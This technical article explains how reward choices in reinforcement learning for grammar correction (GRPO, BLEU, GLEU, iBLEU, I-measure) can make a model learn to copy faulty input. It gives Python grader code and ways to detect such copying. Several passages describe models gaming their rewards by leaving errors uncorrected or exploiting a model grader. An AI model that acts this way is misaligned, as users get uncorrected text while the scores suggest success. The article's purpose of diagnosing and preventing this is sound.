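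In the example with "have", the matching correction "has" earns 10. The copy, the misplaced edit, the freer correction and "had" all earn −3. Editing a faulty sentence therefore never scores below copying it, but a valid correction that the annotator didn't choose scores the same as a copy. If a sentence has two errors and the model fixes one, it earns 4.5. If it also changes a correct word, the reward falls to −3.

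When a sentence is faulty, an empty output scores higher than a copy or a failed correction. If no output in a group improves the sentence, GRPO would therefore reinforce an empty output. Giving empty outputs the lowest reward would avoid this.

Tian and colleagues' reward looks much more favorable to editing than Li and colleagues'. Under it, if a sentence has one possible error and edits succeed half the time, editing has a higher expected reward than copying once the probability of an error exceeds 38%.

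### How GRPO changes the incentive

These thresholds don't carry over directly to GRPO, because it rescales the rewards for each sentence separately. When the input sentence has no errors, Li and colleagues' reward has only two possible values, apart from the small format term. If half the group copies the sentence and half edits it, the copies get an advantage of +1 and the edits −1, whether preserving the sentence earns 4 or 6. The choice between 4 and 6 can affect training only through the format term, so the higher F0.5 they found with 6 may have been due to chance.

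If half the outputs for a faulty sentence are again edits, and half of those edits succeed, the edits average 1.15 more than the copies under Li and colleagues' reward. The standard deviation is 0.91, so the difference is 1.26 standard deviations. On a correct sentence, copies score 2 standard deviations higher than edits. If the model can't tell the two kinds of sentence apart, the pressures to edit and to copy balance when 1.26*p* = 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of sentences that are faulty. This gives *p* = 61%.

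| Reward | Break-even by expected reward | Break-even under GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for a match, 0 otherwise | 67% | 63% |
| Li and colleagues, 4 for preserving | 78% | 61% |
| Li and colleagues, 6 for preserving | 84% | 61% |
| Tian and colleagues | 38% | 63% |

The original rewards look very different, but GRPO makes their incentives almost the same. If a developer removed the division by the standard deviation, the thresholds in the middle column would apply, and Li and colleagues' reward would discourage editing much more strongly.

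The last column assumes large groups and a model that edits half the time. Under Li and colleagues' reward, the break-even is 58% if the model edits 10% of the time and 75% if it edits 90% of the time. The pressure against editing therefore weakens as edits become rarer.

The rewards still differ on sentences that the model can't yet correct. Li and colleagues give a failed attempt 0.15 more than a copy. In a group of 16 outputs, the size they used, one failed attempt among 15 copies gets an advantage of +3.87. This pushes the model away from copying faulty sentences, but a nonsensical change earns as much as a near miss. Under Tian and colleagues' reward, the same group gives no training signal because the failed attempt and the copies all earn −3.

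Han and colleagues criticize the flat 0.1 reward because it gives a partial correction the same score as an edit that damages the meaning. Their own reward gives partial corrections more credit.

### Did the models edit less?

The table compares each model before and after reinforcement learning. The figures for Han and colleagues come from single outputs, before any voting. NaCGEC, CSED-C and NaSGEC-Exam are also sets of Chinese sentences.

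| Study and test set | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Edits per annotator edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues, FCGEC | 58.0 → 60.7 | 46.2 → 47.0 | 55.1 → 57.3 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues, NaCGEC | 47.9 → 62.0 | 41.7 → 47.9 | 46.5 → 58.5 | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Tian and colleagues, NaCGEC | 48.7 → 57.2 | 35.8 → 35.6 | 45.5 → 51.0 | 0.73 → 0.62 |
| Han and colleagues, CSED-C | 37.3 → 39.2 | 35.8 → 35.5 | 37.0 → 38.4 | 0.96 → 0.91 |
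| Han and colleagues, NaSGEC-Exam | 19.9 → 27.7 | 23.0 → 24.2 | 20.5 → 26.9 | 1.16 → 0.87 |

In all five comparisons, the model made fewer edits after reinforcement learning, but recall rose or fell by less than half a point, so most of the dropped edits were ones the annotators hadn't made. None of these models converged on copying the input, though the totals don't show how often they left a faulty sentence unchanged.

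On FCGEC, reinforcement learning contributed little to the high recall that Li and colleagues emphasize. A supervised model that gave corrections directly had a recall of 36.8%. Teaching the model to write out its reasoning first raised this to 46.2%, and reinforcement learning added only 0.8 points. On NaCGEC, which the model was not trained on, the reasoning had reduced precision from 64.0% to 47.9%, and reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss. The final F0.5 was only 0.2 points higher than the direct supervised model's.

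Tian and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the reward itself made a difference. Their reinforcement learning used sentences held back from supervised training, so they also trained a supervised model on all the data for comparison. That model had a precision of 52.2% and a recall of 36.0%, compared with 57.2% and 35.6% after reinforcement learning. Precision rose more, by 8.4 points, in a version that skipped an earlier stage of training on general and correction text.

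The paper credits the reduction in needless edits mainly to the explicit reward for preserving correct sentences. Its test cannot confirm this, because 95.6% of the sentences in the test set, NaCGEC, contain errors. Most of the measured gain must therefore come from more selective editing within faulty sentences. The model may have learned this from the correct sentences or from the penalty for failed edits.

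The two sets of NaCGEC scores are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues list an F0.5 of 57.9 for the older model BART, while Tian and colleagues list 35.9.

### Voting and agreement between outputs

Han and colleagues changed GRPO as well as the reward. Their method, GLPO, finds the most common output in each group. If another output has a higher reward, GLPO adds the difference in reward to that output's advantage. In a group of seven copies and one exact correction, the correction's advantage rises from about 2.5 to 5.9. GLPO adds this bonus after dividing by the standard deviation, so the bonus depends on the size of the reward. A group consisting only of copies still gives no training signal.

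On CSED-C, GLPO and ordinary GRPO performed about the same on single outputs, with F0.5 scores of 38.4 and 38.7. When the researchers sampled 32 corrections and took the most common one, GLPO scored 47.7, GRPO 46.9, and the model without reinforcement learning 46.4. Voting therefore improved the score much more than reinforcement learning did. Han and colleagues attribute a 0.4-point difference in another comparison to training noise, so GLPO's 0.8-point lead over GRPO is weak evidence that it is better.

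In the same study, the training data affected the amount of editing more than the reward did. With voting, a model trained on CSED-C made 0.85 edits per annotator edit on the CSED-C test set, while one trained on NaSGEC-Exam made 0.55.

Han and colleagues also found that models trained without written reasoning produced nearly identical outputs each time they were given the same sentence. With so little difference between outputs to compare, reinforcement learning did not improve these models.

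*CEC-Zero* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces spelling errors into clean Chinese sentences and trains a model to remove them. One part of the reward measures how close an output is in meaning to the clean sentence. The other part rewards agreement among outputs by measuring how close each one is to the largest cluster.

Both parts of the reward can favor copying. A sentence with one wrong character may be very similar in meaning to the correct one. The first part gives no credit below a chosen similarity threshold, so a copy with a similarity of 0.97 scores 0.7 if the threshold is 0.90 but zero if it is 0.98. If every output is a copy, the outputs agree perfectly and get the full score on the second part. Lin and colleagues nevertheless report large improvements in spelling correction, so their model evidently did not end up just copying its input.

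### When restraint becomes under-correction

Reducing edits helps a model that over-corrects, but only up to a point. Karpo and Chernodub found this limit in experiments that used prompts instead of training. They first asked seven language models to correct errors, then told them to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase. Recall fell by 6 to 22 points, but precision rose enough to improve F0.5 for six of the seven models.

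Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its precision rose from 57.6% to 70.2% and its recall fell from 51.1% to 30.7%, which left F0.5 almost unchanged at about 56. It made 0.44 edits per annotator edit, down from 0.89. For a user who wants most errors corrected, the second version is worse despite its similar F0.5.

Putting more sentences into one prompt also reduced editing. Qwen3-8B left 43.8% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 80.7% when it received 120 at once. Its F0.5 was highest with five sentences per prompt, while three stronger models did best with 15. Karpo and Chernodub suggest that larger prompts spread the model's attention more thinly, but they did not test this. Fluency, measured separately, fell almost steadily as the number of sentences grew, because the models left more awkward wording in place.

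With careful prompting, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3 on the BEA-2019 test set, only 0.4 points below the best fine-tuned single model. A developer who mainly wants to reduce over-correction may therefore not need reinforcement learning.

A prompt that works for one model can make another correct far too few errors. Karpo and Chernodub gave Qwen3-8B 15 sentences at a time with a prompt tuned for Gemini 3 Flash. Its precision was 61.5%, almost the same as the 61.2% it had achieved with an untuned prompt and five sentences at a time, but its recall fell from 30.2% to 6.8%. It made only about one edit for every nine the annotators made.

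## Writing a grader that sees the source text

OpenAI's text-similarity grader has an option called "gleu", which the documentation defines as Google BLEU. It compares the output only with the reference and has no penalty for copying. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* describes training on a different metric, also called GLEU, and a developer looking for that metric in a hosted service may confuse the two.

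### Google BLEU is not GLEU

Google BLEU comes from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), in which Wu, Schuster and colleagues needed a reward for single translations and considered BLEU unsuitable for single sentences. They count the runs of one, two, three and four words together. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that match, recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that match, and the score is the smaller of the two:

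$$\text{Google BLEU} = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{\max(n\text{-grams in the output},\ n\text{-grams in the reference})}.$$

The 20-token example sentence has 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 = 74 n-grams, and "have" belongs to ten of them. The copy therefore matches 64 and scores 64/74, or 0.865, under Google BLEU, slightly more than its 0.858 under BLEU. The valid correction "had" also scores 0.865, while the misplaced edit and the freer correction both score 0.730. The gap between the two metrics is larger for copies of short sentences. An 8-token copy with one wrong word in the middle scores 0.62 under Google BLEU and 0.50 under BLEU.

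One advantage of Google BLEU over BLEU as a reward is that it gives partial credit to an output with no four-word match, because it adds up the n-gram counts instead of multiplying four precisions.

The name GLEU has caused confusion for years. Wu and colleagues used it for their score, now also called Google BLEU, in the same year that Napoles and colleagues published GLEU+. A footnote in the GLEU+ paper distinguishes that metric from a third GLEU, a 2007 measure of fluency. NLTK's `sentence_gleu` and the file *GLEUAlgorithm.cs* in Microsoft's evaluation library for .NET both compute Google BLEU. Hugging Face avoids the problem by naming its version `google_bleu`. Developers can usually tell the metrics apart by their inputs, because the grammar-correction metric needs the source text as well as an output and a reference.

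Microsoft's fine-tuning guide for Azure OpenAI defines "gleu" the same way OpenAI does. A separate Microsoft page on evaluation graders describes it as Google's variant of BLEU. That page also has a sample grader that passes any output with a BLEU score of at least 0.8, so the example sentence would pass with its error uncorrected.

NLTK's function also expects lists of words. If a program passes it plain strings, it counts runs of characters instead, and the copy scores 0.967. With several references, the function uses whichever gives the highest score, so a copy scores 1 if any annotator left the sentence unchanged.

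### Services that accept custom graders

OpenAI is deprecating its graders along with the evaluation and fine-tuning workflows that use them. Its *Deprecations* page lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for evaluation graders. OpenAI is ending fine-tuning in stages. Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on July 2. The rest have until January 6, 2027.

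OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning has probably ended already. In June 2026, OpenAI's guide listed o4-mini as the only model that supported it, and by August OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions to shut down on October 23.

Azure offers the same types of grader for longer. In June, it supported training o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. Under Microsoft's schedule at the time, existing customers can train o4-mini until at least April 16, 2027, and new customers can do so until the base model retires on October 16, 2026. The GPT-5 base model retires on February 6, 2027.

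Several other services run reward code that the customer writes:

- Amazon Bedrock calls a function on Amazon's Lambda service. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists three models, Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B, and names GRPO as the training algorithm.
- Amazon SageMaker AI also accepts code-based rewards. AWS's *RFT* page describes training records that carry extra data for the reward function, which is where the source text can go.
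- Google Cloud trains Gemini models on customers' own reward functions, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The sample job in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* generates 16 outputs per prompt and sends them to a scoring program on Cloud Run.
- Fireworks AI accepts code that returns a score from 0 to 1, as Fireworks AI's *Evaluators* explains.

The recipes below use OpenAI's and Azure's field names, but the Python code needs only small changes to run elsewhere.

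### Adding the source to a ready-made grader

Each row of a training file contains the prompt and any extra fields that the grader needs. The grader reads those fields as `item` and the model's output as `sample`. The developer should store the unedited sentence in a separate `source` field, next to the `reference`. The prompt also contains the sentence, but usually after an instruction such as "Correct the grammar", whose words would distort the n-gram counts if the grader used the prompt as the source.

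A text-similarity grader has room for only two texts, as OpenAI's API reference shows. But a multigrader can combine several graders with a formula, and subtraction is among the operations it allows. Two similarity graders are enough to penalize copying:

| Grader | Text to score | Text to compare it with | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `to_reference` | `sample.output_text` | `item.reference` | `gleu` |
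| `to_source` | `sample.output_text` | `item.source` | `gleu` |

The formula is then

`0.9 * to_reference - 0.1 * to_source + 0.1`

This is iBLEU with α = 0.9, using Google BLEU in place of BLEU because the documentation doesn't specify whether the "bleu" option applies smoothing. Without smoothing, many short outputs would score zero. Adding 0.1 keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and has no effect on training.

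Under this formula, the matching correction "has" scores 0.914, "had" scores 0.792, the copy scores 0.778, and the misplaced edit scores 0.670. The penalty breaks the tie between "had" and the copy without any custom code. The freer correction still scores well below the copy, at 0.684.

### GLEU in a Python grader

Computing GLEU itself requires a Python grader. The function below follows the GLEU+ formula for one reference.

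```python
import re
from collections import Counter
from math import exp, log

def ngrams(text, n):
    words = re.findall(r"\w+|[^\w\s]", text)
    return Counter(zip(*(words[i:] for i in range(n))))

def grade(sample, item):
    texts = (sample["output_text"], item["source"], item["reference"])
    score = 0.0
    for n in range(1, 5):
        out, src, ref = (ngrams(t, n) for t in texts)
        if n == 1:
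            if not out:
                return 0.0
            score += min(0, 1 - ref.total() / out.total())  # brevity penalty
        matches = (out & ref).total()
        left_in = ((out & src) - (out & ref)).total()
        score += log(max(matches - left_in, 1) / max(out.total(), 1)) / 4
    return exp(score)
```

For each n-gram, `&` takes the smaller of two counts, and `-` subtracts one count from the other and drops any result below zero. `left_in` is therefore the number that GLEU subtracts. On the four example outputs, the function should return 1.000 for "has", 0.858 for "had", 0.708 for the copy and 0.541 for the misplaced edit.

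The expression `max(matches - left_in, 1)` replaces any numerator below one with one, which gives the same result as the official smoothing option. Without it, Python raises an error whenever the numerator is zero or negative. OpenAI's service gives a grade of 0 when this happens, so training would continue and the developer might never notice. On Azure, the whole job fails if the grader raises too many errors.

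The function splits all three texts into words and punctuation marks in the same way. If it split them only at spaces, "noon." in the output would not match "noon ." in a reference with spaces around its punctuation, and the model could earn a higher reward by writing the extra space.

OpenAI's and Azure's Python environments have no network access and don't include gec-metrics, so the developer has to paste the GLEU code into the grader. They do include NLTK, so the developer could easily import `sentence_gleu` and end up with Google BLEU again. Outside the service, the developer can compare the pasted function with the gec-metrics code, which computes the same precision from a different set of counts.

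GLEU still gives "our manager never decided" the same score as "our manager had decided", 0.858. To catch the change of meaning, a multigrader can multiply the GLEU score by the score from a model grader, a second language model that scores outputs according to written instructions. If the model grader returns 0 when an output changes the source's meaning and 1 otherwise, the output with "never" drops to 0, while the copy of the source stays at 0.708 and the output with "had" stays at 0.858.

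The grader's instructions need to include the source text. OpenAI's sample prompt gives the judge only the reference and the answer, and allows half credit if the two are somewhat similar in meaning. An uncorrected copy of the source would easily earn that. OpenAI also warns that models can learn to exploit a model grader, and recommends comparing its scores with those of human experts.

### Which changes affect training

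Under GRPO, subtracting the copy's score from every reward changes nothing, because that score is the same for the whole group. Dividing by the largest possible gain, so that the reward becomes the share of the gap between the copy and a perfect score, doesn't help either. For any positive number *a* and any number *b* that are the same for the whole group,

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - \text{mean}(a r + b)}{\text{std}(a r + b)} = \frac{a\,(r_i - \text{mean}(r))}{a\,\text{std}(r)} = A_i.$$

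If the training method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, *a* changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, but *b* still cancels. Wu and colleagues used such a method, subtracting the average score of 15 sampled translations.

Even in a policy-gradient method that subtracts no average at all, a constant *c* has no effect on the average update. Such methods multiply the reward by the gradient of the output's log probability. With *X* for the prompt and *Y* for an output, the contribution of the constant is

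$$\sum_Y P(Y \mid X)\, c\, \nabla \log P(Y \mid X) = c\, \nabla \sum_Y P(Y \mid X) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting the copy's score can make the updates less noisy, but on average they point in the same direction. This more general result is useful for hosted services, because OpenAI's guide says only that the service uses policy-gradient updates and doesn't name the algorithm.

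A new reward therefore changes what the model learns only if it changes the order of the outputs or the relative distances between their scores. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the four example outputs form one group. The last two rows use a cut-off, which gives each output the amount by which it outscores the copy, or zero if it scores no higher.

| Reward | "has" | "had" | Copy | Misplaced edit |
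| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | +1.39 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.43 |
| BLEU minus the copy's score | +1.39 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.43 |
| Google BLEU | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| iBLEU, α = 0.9 | +1.43 | +0.06 | −0.09 | −1.39 |
| iBLEU, α = 0.6 | +1.51 | +0.23 | −0.62 | −1.12 |
| GLEU | +1.31 | +0.48 | −0.40 | −1.38 |
| BLEU with a cut-off | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GLEU with a cut-off | +1.50 | +0.33 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

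GLEU and iBLEU both score "had" higher than the copy. The iBLEU gap is small at α = 0.9, but its effect on the normalized advantage depends on the rest of the group. In a group of three copies and one "had", the correction would get an advantage of +1.73 under either metric.

Lowering α to 0.6 puts the freer correction above the copy, which GLEU does not do, but it also shrinks the penalty for harmful edits. The misplaced edit now scores only 0.033 less than the copy, while a matching correction gains 0.142, as it does at every α. A model could therefore make about four harmful edits for each matching correction and still score no worse than if it had copied the input. When α is below about 0.49, the misplaced edit scores higher than the copy. For grammar correction, GLEU is the better choice because it penalizes only leftover text that the reference doesn't contain.

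The cut-off, by contrast, stops a harmful edit from scoring below a copy. This could help a model that copies almost every time. In a group of copies with one edit, a good edit still gets a large positive advantage, but a harmful one produces no signal instead of a large negative advantage. Edits should then become more common even if most of them fail. Once the model edits regularly, though, the cut-off removes a useful distinction between leaving an error in place and adding a second one, so it makes more sense as a temporary measure than as the final reward. It also works better with GLEU than with BLEU, because "had" still earns nothing under BLEU.

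### Sentences that are already correct

The GLEU function above needs no special case for rows whose source is already correct, because copying the source earns the full score of 1 on those rows.

When the source sentence is already correct and matches the reference, both iBLEU terms compare the output with the same text, so the reward becomes (2α − 1) × BLEU. If α is above 0.5, the similarity penalty lowers a copy's score, but the copy still ranks highest. The factor 2α − 1 is the same for the whole group, so GRPO treats these rows as it would under plain BLEU. At α = 0.5 all outputs get the same reward, and below that the reward favors damaging correct sentences.

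A cut-off needs an exception for sentences that are already correct. Copying one gets the highest possible score, so no output can exceed it and every reward is zero. The model would learn to attempt corrections in faulty sentences but would never learn to leave correct ones alone. The grader should use the cut-off only if `source` and `reference` differ, and plain GLEU otherwise. Any fixed deduction for exact copies should have the same exception, as it does in the simplification reward by Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues.

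The training data should include some correct sentences, because without them a model that over-corrects would have no examples of when to stop. But OpenAI advises against datasets in which one answer dominates, because the model can learn to guess it, and in a dataset of mostly correct sentences that answer is "return the input unchanged". A developer who wants more restraint under GRPO should add correct sentences rather than raise the reward for preserving them, since GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The model learns nothing from correct sentences it already copies every time, so including them wastes computing time.

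Sentences that need no correction also raise the average reward, which can hide copying. AWS suggests that reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary if a model's average reward is already above 95%. In the largest corpus that Sakaguchi and colleagues used, 65% of the sentences had no corrections. If the other 35% resembled the example, a model that only copied would average 0.953 on Google BLEU, which is above that threshold. A separate average for the sentences that need correction would make the copying easier to detect, because the same model would score 0.865 on them.

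## Checking for copying before, during and after training

The average reward can rise whether a model is correcting errors or copying them. A few extra measurements can distinguish the two, and most need only the grader and a program that compares strings.

### Before training

Before paying for a training run, a developer should take a sample of the data and score four texts for each row: the unchanged source, the source without its last 20% of words, the untrained model's output and, where there are several references, one human reference scored against the others. OpenAI documents an endpoint that runs a grader on one chosen output without starting a training job. A Python grader can also run on the developer's computer.

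Suppose one annotator corrected the example sentence with "has" and another with "had", and the untrained model produced the longer rewrite with "all reports" and "by Friday". The table shows each text's score against the "had" reference.

| Text | BLEU | GLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other annotator's correction ("has") | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| Unchanged source | 0.858 | 0.708 |
| Source without its last four tokens | 0.635 | 0.477 |
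| Untrained model's rewrite | 0.419 | 0.419 |

If a copy of the input scores higher than the human text on rows that need a change, the reward ranks outputs wrongly and the developer should replace it before training. BLEU scores the two equally here, while GLEU scores the human text higher. The developer should also count the rows where the copy wins or ties, because an average can hide many such rows.

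Even under GLEU, the model in the last line of the table starts with a lower score than the copy, so it can raise its reward by learning to copy as well as by learning to make smaller corrections. Asking for minimal edits in the prompt may raise its starting score above the copy's. The shortened source scores lowest of the three human-written texts here, but under SARI it often scores higher than the full copy.

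The human text should be removed from the references used to score it. Alva-Manchego and colleagues sampled one of TurkCorpus's eight references for each test sentence and reported a BLEU score of 97.41 for these human simplifications, compared with 77.21 in *MUSS* on the validation set. The sampled text was probably still among the references when they computed the higher score. For a fair comparison, the copied input should also be scored against the reduced set. If the dataset has only one reference per row, a second person can correct about a hundred rows for this test.

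The developer should also record how many rows have a source identical to the reference. *A Comprehensive Survey of Grammar Error Correction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists the share of sentences that annotators changed in the main English datasets, which is 38% in NUCLE (essays by students in Singapore), 42% in Lang-8, 62% in FCE and 86% in JFLEG. A model that copied everything would therefore match the annotator exactly on 62% of NUCLE's sentences. When comparing source and reference, the developer should ignore differences in spacing and quotation marks, which would otherwise make unchanged rows look edited. It is also worth reading a few unchanged rows, because they can contain errors that the annotator missed.

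### During training

Three measurements on a fixed set of held-out rows can reveal copying while training is still under way:

- the exact-copy rate, which is the share of outputs identical to the source
- the edit rate, here the number of words changed per row, next to the same figure for the references
- the reward minus the copy score, which is zero for a copy

Subtracting the copy score doesn't change GRPO's updates, but it makes a chart easier to read. The developer should report all three separately for rows that need a change and rows that don't.

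The next table uses invented data. Of 1,000 rows, 300 are already correct and the other 700 each have one wrong word, like the example. For each of those 700, the model makes the matching correction, writes the longer rewrite or copies the source. When it edits a correct row, it changes two words. The reward is GLEU, and two training runs start from the same model.

| Measurement | Start | Run A | Run B |
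| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward, all rows | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Faulty rows matched / rewritten / copied | 280 / 350 / 70 | 420 / 210 / 70 | 175 / 35 / 490 |
| Copy rate, all rows | 13% | 28% | 78% |
| Copy rate, faulty rows | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Copy rate, correct rows | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Words changed per faulty row (references: 1) | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.55 |
| Words changed per correct row (references: 0) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
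| Reward minus copy score, faulty rows | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Reward minus copy score, correct rows | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Both runs raise the average reward from 0.71 to 0.83. Run A still repairs 90% of the faulty rows, as the model did at the start, while run B repairs only 30%. Run B's reward rises because it stops editing correct sentences, which is an improvement, and because it replaces long rewrites that scored 0.419 with copies that score 0.708. On the faulty rows, even the reward minus the copy score rises, because the few remaining edits are mostly exact matches, but the copy rate shows the problem immediately.

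The overall copy rate is less reliable because opposite mistakes can offset each other. In Run A, the model left 70 errors in place and needlessly changed 90 correct sentences, yet its 28% copy rate was close to the 30% that would result from copying only the rows that were already correct.

The edit rate can also mislead on its own. A model that copies five faulty rows out of six and changes six words in the sixth averages one changed word per row, the same as the references.

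An exact-copy count leaves out outputs that differ from the source only in punctuation, so it helps to count those as well. It also leaves out shortened copies, which the developer can detect by tracking output length relative to the source and the share of new words. EASSE reports both. In Alva-Manchego and colleagues' analysis, an older simplification system called Hybrid left only 3% of sentences unchanged, but its outputs averaged 57% of the source's length and only 1% of their words were new, so it was mostly deleting words.

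Under GRPO, the share of groups that contain only copies is also useful to track. Those groups give no training signal, so a steady rise in their share on faulty rows is a reason to stop the run and return to an earlier version of the model.

### Scoring individual edits

After training, the developer needs a measure other than the reward, which the model may have learned to exploit. For grammar correction, researchers often score only the edits, as *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) notes.

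An edit consists of a position in the source and the text that replaces it. A true positive (TP) is a system edit that matches a reference edit, a false positive (FP) is a system edit that matches none, and a false negative (FN) is a reference edit that the system didn't make. Precision, recall and F0.5 are then

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P R}{0.25\,P + R}.$$

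A system that makes one of three needed edits and no others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. Its F1, which weights precision and recall equally, is 0.5, while its F0.5 is 0.71. A model that edits rarely but accurately therefore scores higher on F0.5 than on F1.

The hard part is deciding where one edit ends and another begins. *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) gives an example in which the system inserted "a" before "word", while the annotator had recorded the same correction as replacing "word" with "a word". An earlier scoring program marked the system wrong. The paper's MaxMatch (M2) scorer tries different ways of dividing the system's changes into edits and uses the one that matches the most annotator edits. By default, it allows up to two unchanged words inside an edit.

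ERRANT, from *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017), uses the same alignment program to extract edits from the output and the reference, then counts those with the same position and replacement. MaxMatch tends to give slightly higher scores because it can merge two nearby wrong edits into one, so a comparison of scores before and after training should use the same scorer for both.

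ERRANT also sorts edits into 25 types and labels each one as fixing a missing, unnecessary or wrong word. This can reveal a model that copies some types of error but corrects others. When Bryant and colleagues analyzed 12 systems from CoNLL-2014, five had corrected no unnecessary words, although these made up about a quarter of all errors. One of those five finished third in the competition.

### Why doing nothing and doing harm both score zero

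A system that changes nothing has no true or false positives, so its precision is 0/0, which scorers conventionally set to 1. Its recall is 0, so its F0.5 is 0. A system that makes only wrong edits also has an F0.5 of 0, because its precision and recall are both 0. A developer can tell which system left the text in better condition by looking at precision separately, but not from F0.5 alone.

Averaging sentence scores can also reward copying. gec-metrics' *Source code for gec_metrics.metrics.base* sets precision to 1 if there are no false positives and recall to 1 if there are no false negatives, so a copy of an already correct sentence gets an F0.5 of 1. On the invented dataset, a model that copied all 1,000 rows would average 0.30. The corpus score in gec-metrics' *Source code for gec_metrics.metrics.errant* adds up the edits from all sentences before calculating the score, and would correctly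 give this model 0.

F0.5 can also be higher for the worse of two models. In the next table, each changed word in the invented runs counts as one edit, although ERRANT would merge some of these edits. The last three scores come from CLEME2.0, a metric that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed to separate different kinds of failure.

| Score | Run A | Run B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 23% | 42% |
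| Recall | 60% | 25% |
| F0.5 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Wrong correction: errors changed, but not as in the reference | 30% | 5% |
| Under-correction: errors left unchanged | 10% | 70% |
| Over-correction: share of the model's edits made where the reference has none | 66% | 49% |

Run B scores higher than Run A on F0.5, although it leaves 70% of the errors uncorrected, because Run A's long rewrites contain many edits that no annotator made. CLEME2.0's under-correction score shows the copying clearly. Its wrong-correction score must be interpreted more carefully, since it counts both "had" and "banana" as wrong when the reference correction is "has".

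Ye and colleagues also combine their scores into one number. With their weights for whole test sets, a system that does nothing gets 0.40 if its undefined over-correction score counts as zero, while one that changes every error wrongly and makes no other edits gets 0.20. The combined score distinguishes the two systems, but 0.40 could easily be mistaken for the score of a working system, so the separate scores are more useful here. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) proposes a version of ERRANT in which an edit can partially match a reference edit, and whatever remains unmatched counts as over-correction or under-correction.

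### The I-measure

Felice and Briscoe (2015), in *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction*, had tried to solve the problem of the two zeros by measuring improvement over the source. Their I-measure aligns source, output and reference word by word. It counts true negatives (TN), the words that the system was right to leave alone, as well as the other three categories. A word that is different in all three texts counts as both a false positive and a false negative, and *D* is the number of such words. The weighted accuracy is

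$$W = \frac{2\,TP + TN}{2\,(TP+FP) + TN + FN - 1.5\,D}.$$

The weight of 2 makes a correction worth more than an unchanged word, and a needless change worse than a missed error. The program then compares the output's accuracy with that of an unchanged copy:

$$I = \begin{cases} \dfrac{W - W_{\text{copy}}}{1 - W_{\text{copy}}} & \text{if } W > W_{\text{copy}} \\[6pt] \dfrac{W}{W_{\text{copy}}} - 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

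On the usual example sentence, a copy scores 0, a perfect correction scores 1, and an output worse than the source scores below 0.

| Output | Weighted accuracy | I-measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching correction ("has") | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Copy ("have") | 0.950 | 0 |
| Valid but unmatched correction ("had") | 0.927 | −0.024 |
| Misplaced edit ("have", "arrive") | 0.857 | −0.098 |
| Freer correction | 0.766 | −0.194 |

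The I-measure separates the copy from the misplaced edit, but it scores "had" below the copy and the freer correction below everything else. With few references, it would be a poor training reward because it scores many real improvements as damage.

Felice and Briscoe applied the I-measure to 12 CoNLL-2014 systems, and only one scored higher than the unchanged source. That system, UFC, made 19 correct word changes and 7 wrong ones in 711 sentences, for an I-measure of 0.0135. It ranked tenth under MaxMatch. Felice and Briscoe argue that users are better served by a system that reliably makes small improvements than by one that fixes many errors but adds others. However, some of the changes counted as wrong were probably valid.

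Human judgments haven't settled how good the I-measure is. It did poorly against the 2015 judgments but well in a 2019 study by Napoles, Nădejde and Tetreault, which Bryant and colleagues summarize in their survey. In that study, its correlations with human scores were 0.82 on learners' exam answers, 0.85 on Wikipedia text and 0.92 on text from Yahoo, compared with 0.86, 0.35 and 0.58 for MaxMatch. The I-measure is worth reporting as a second measure, but a negative value isn't enough to conclude that the model does harm without reading its outputs.

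### Comparing outputs with the source

The most direct test is to ask people whether the model improved the text. For each row the model changed, raters should see the source and the output in random order, without labels. They should not see the reference, because it might lead them to favor its wording. They should say which version is better, or call it a tie, and say whether the two mean the same thing. The sample should include rows that were already correct, because needless edits only show up there.

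When the output is an exact copy of the input, raters have no differences to compare. They can instead read the copied sentence in a mixed set of single sentences and say whether it needs correcting. Their answers help show whether the model was right to leave the sentence unchanged, even where the annotator missed an error or made an optional change.

Such a test needs many sentences. In the 2019 study, agreement between judges was 0.3 to 0.6 for single sentences but at least 0.9 for whole systems. With 200 pairs, chance can move a preference rate by about seven percentage points in either direction. The developer should run the same test on the untrained model, because a trained model's output can be preferred to the source and still be worse than it was before training.

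### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The copy rate rises on rows that need a change, and recall falls while precision holds or rises | Copying | Raters say that most of the copied sentences need correcting |
| The copy rate rises mainly on rows that were already correct, and recall holds | Justified restraint | Raters accept most of the copied sentences |
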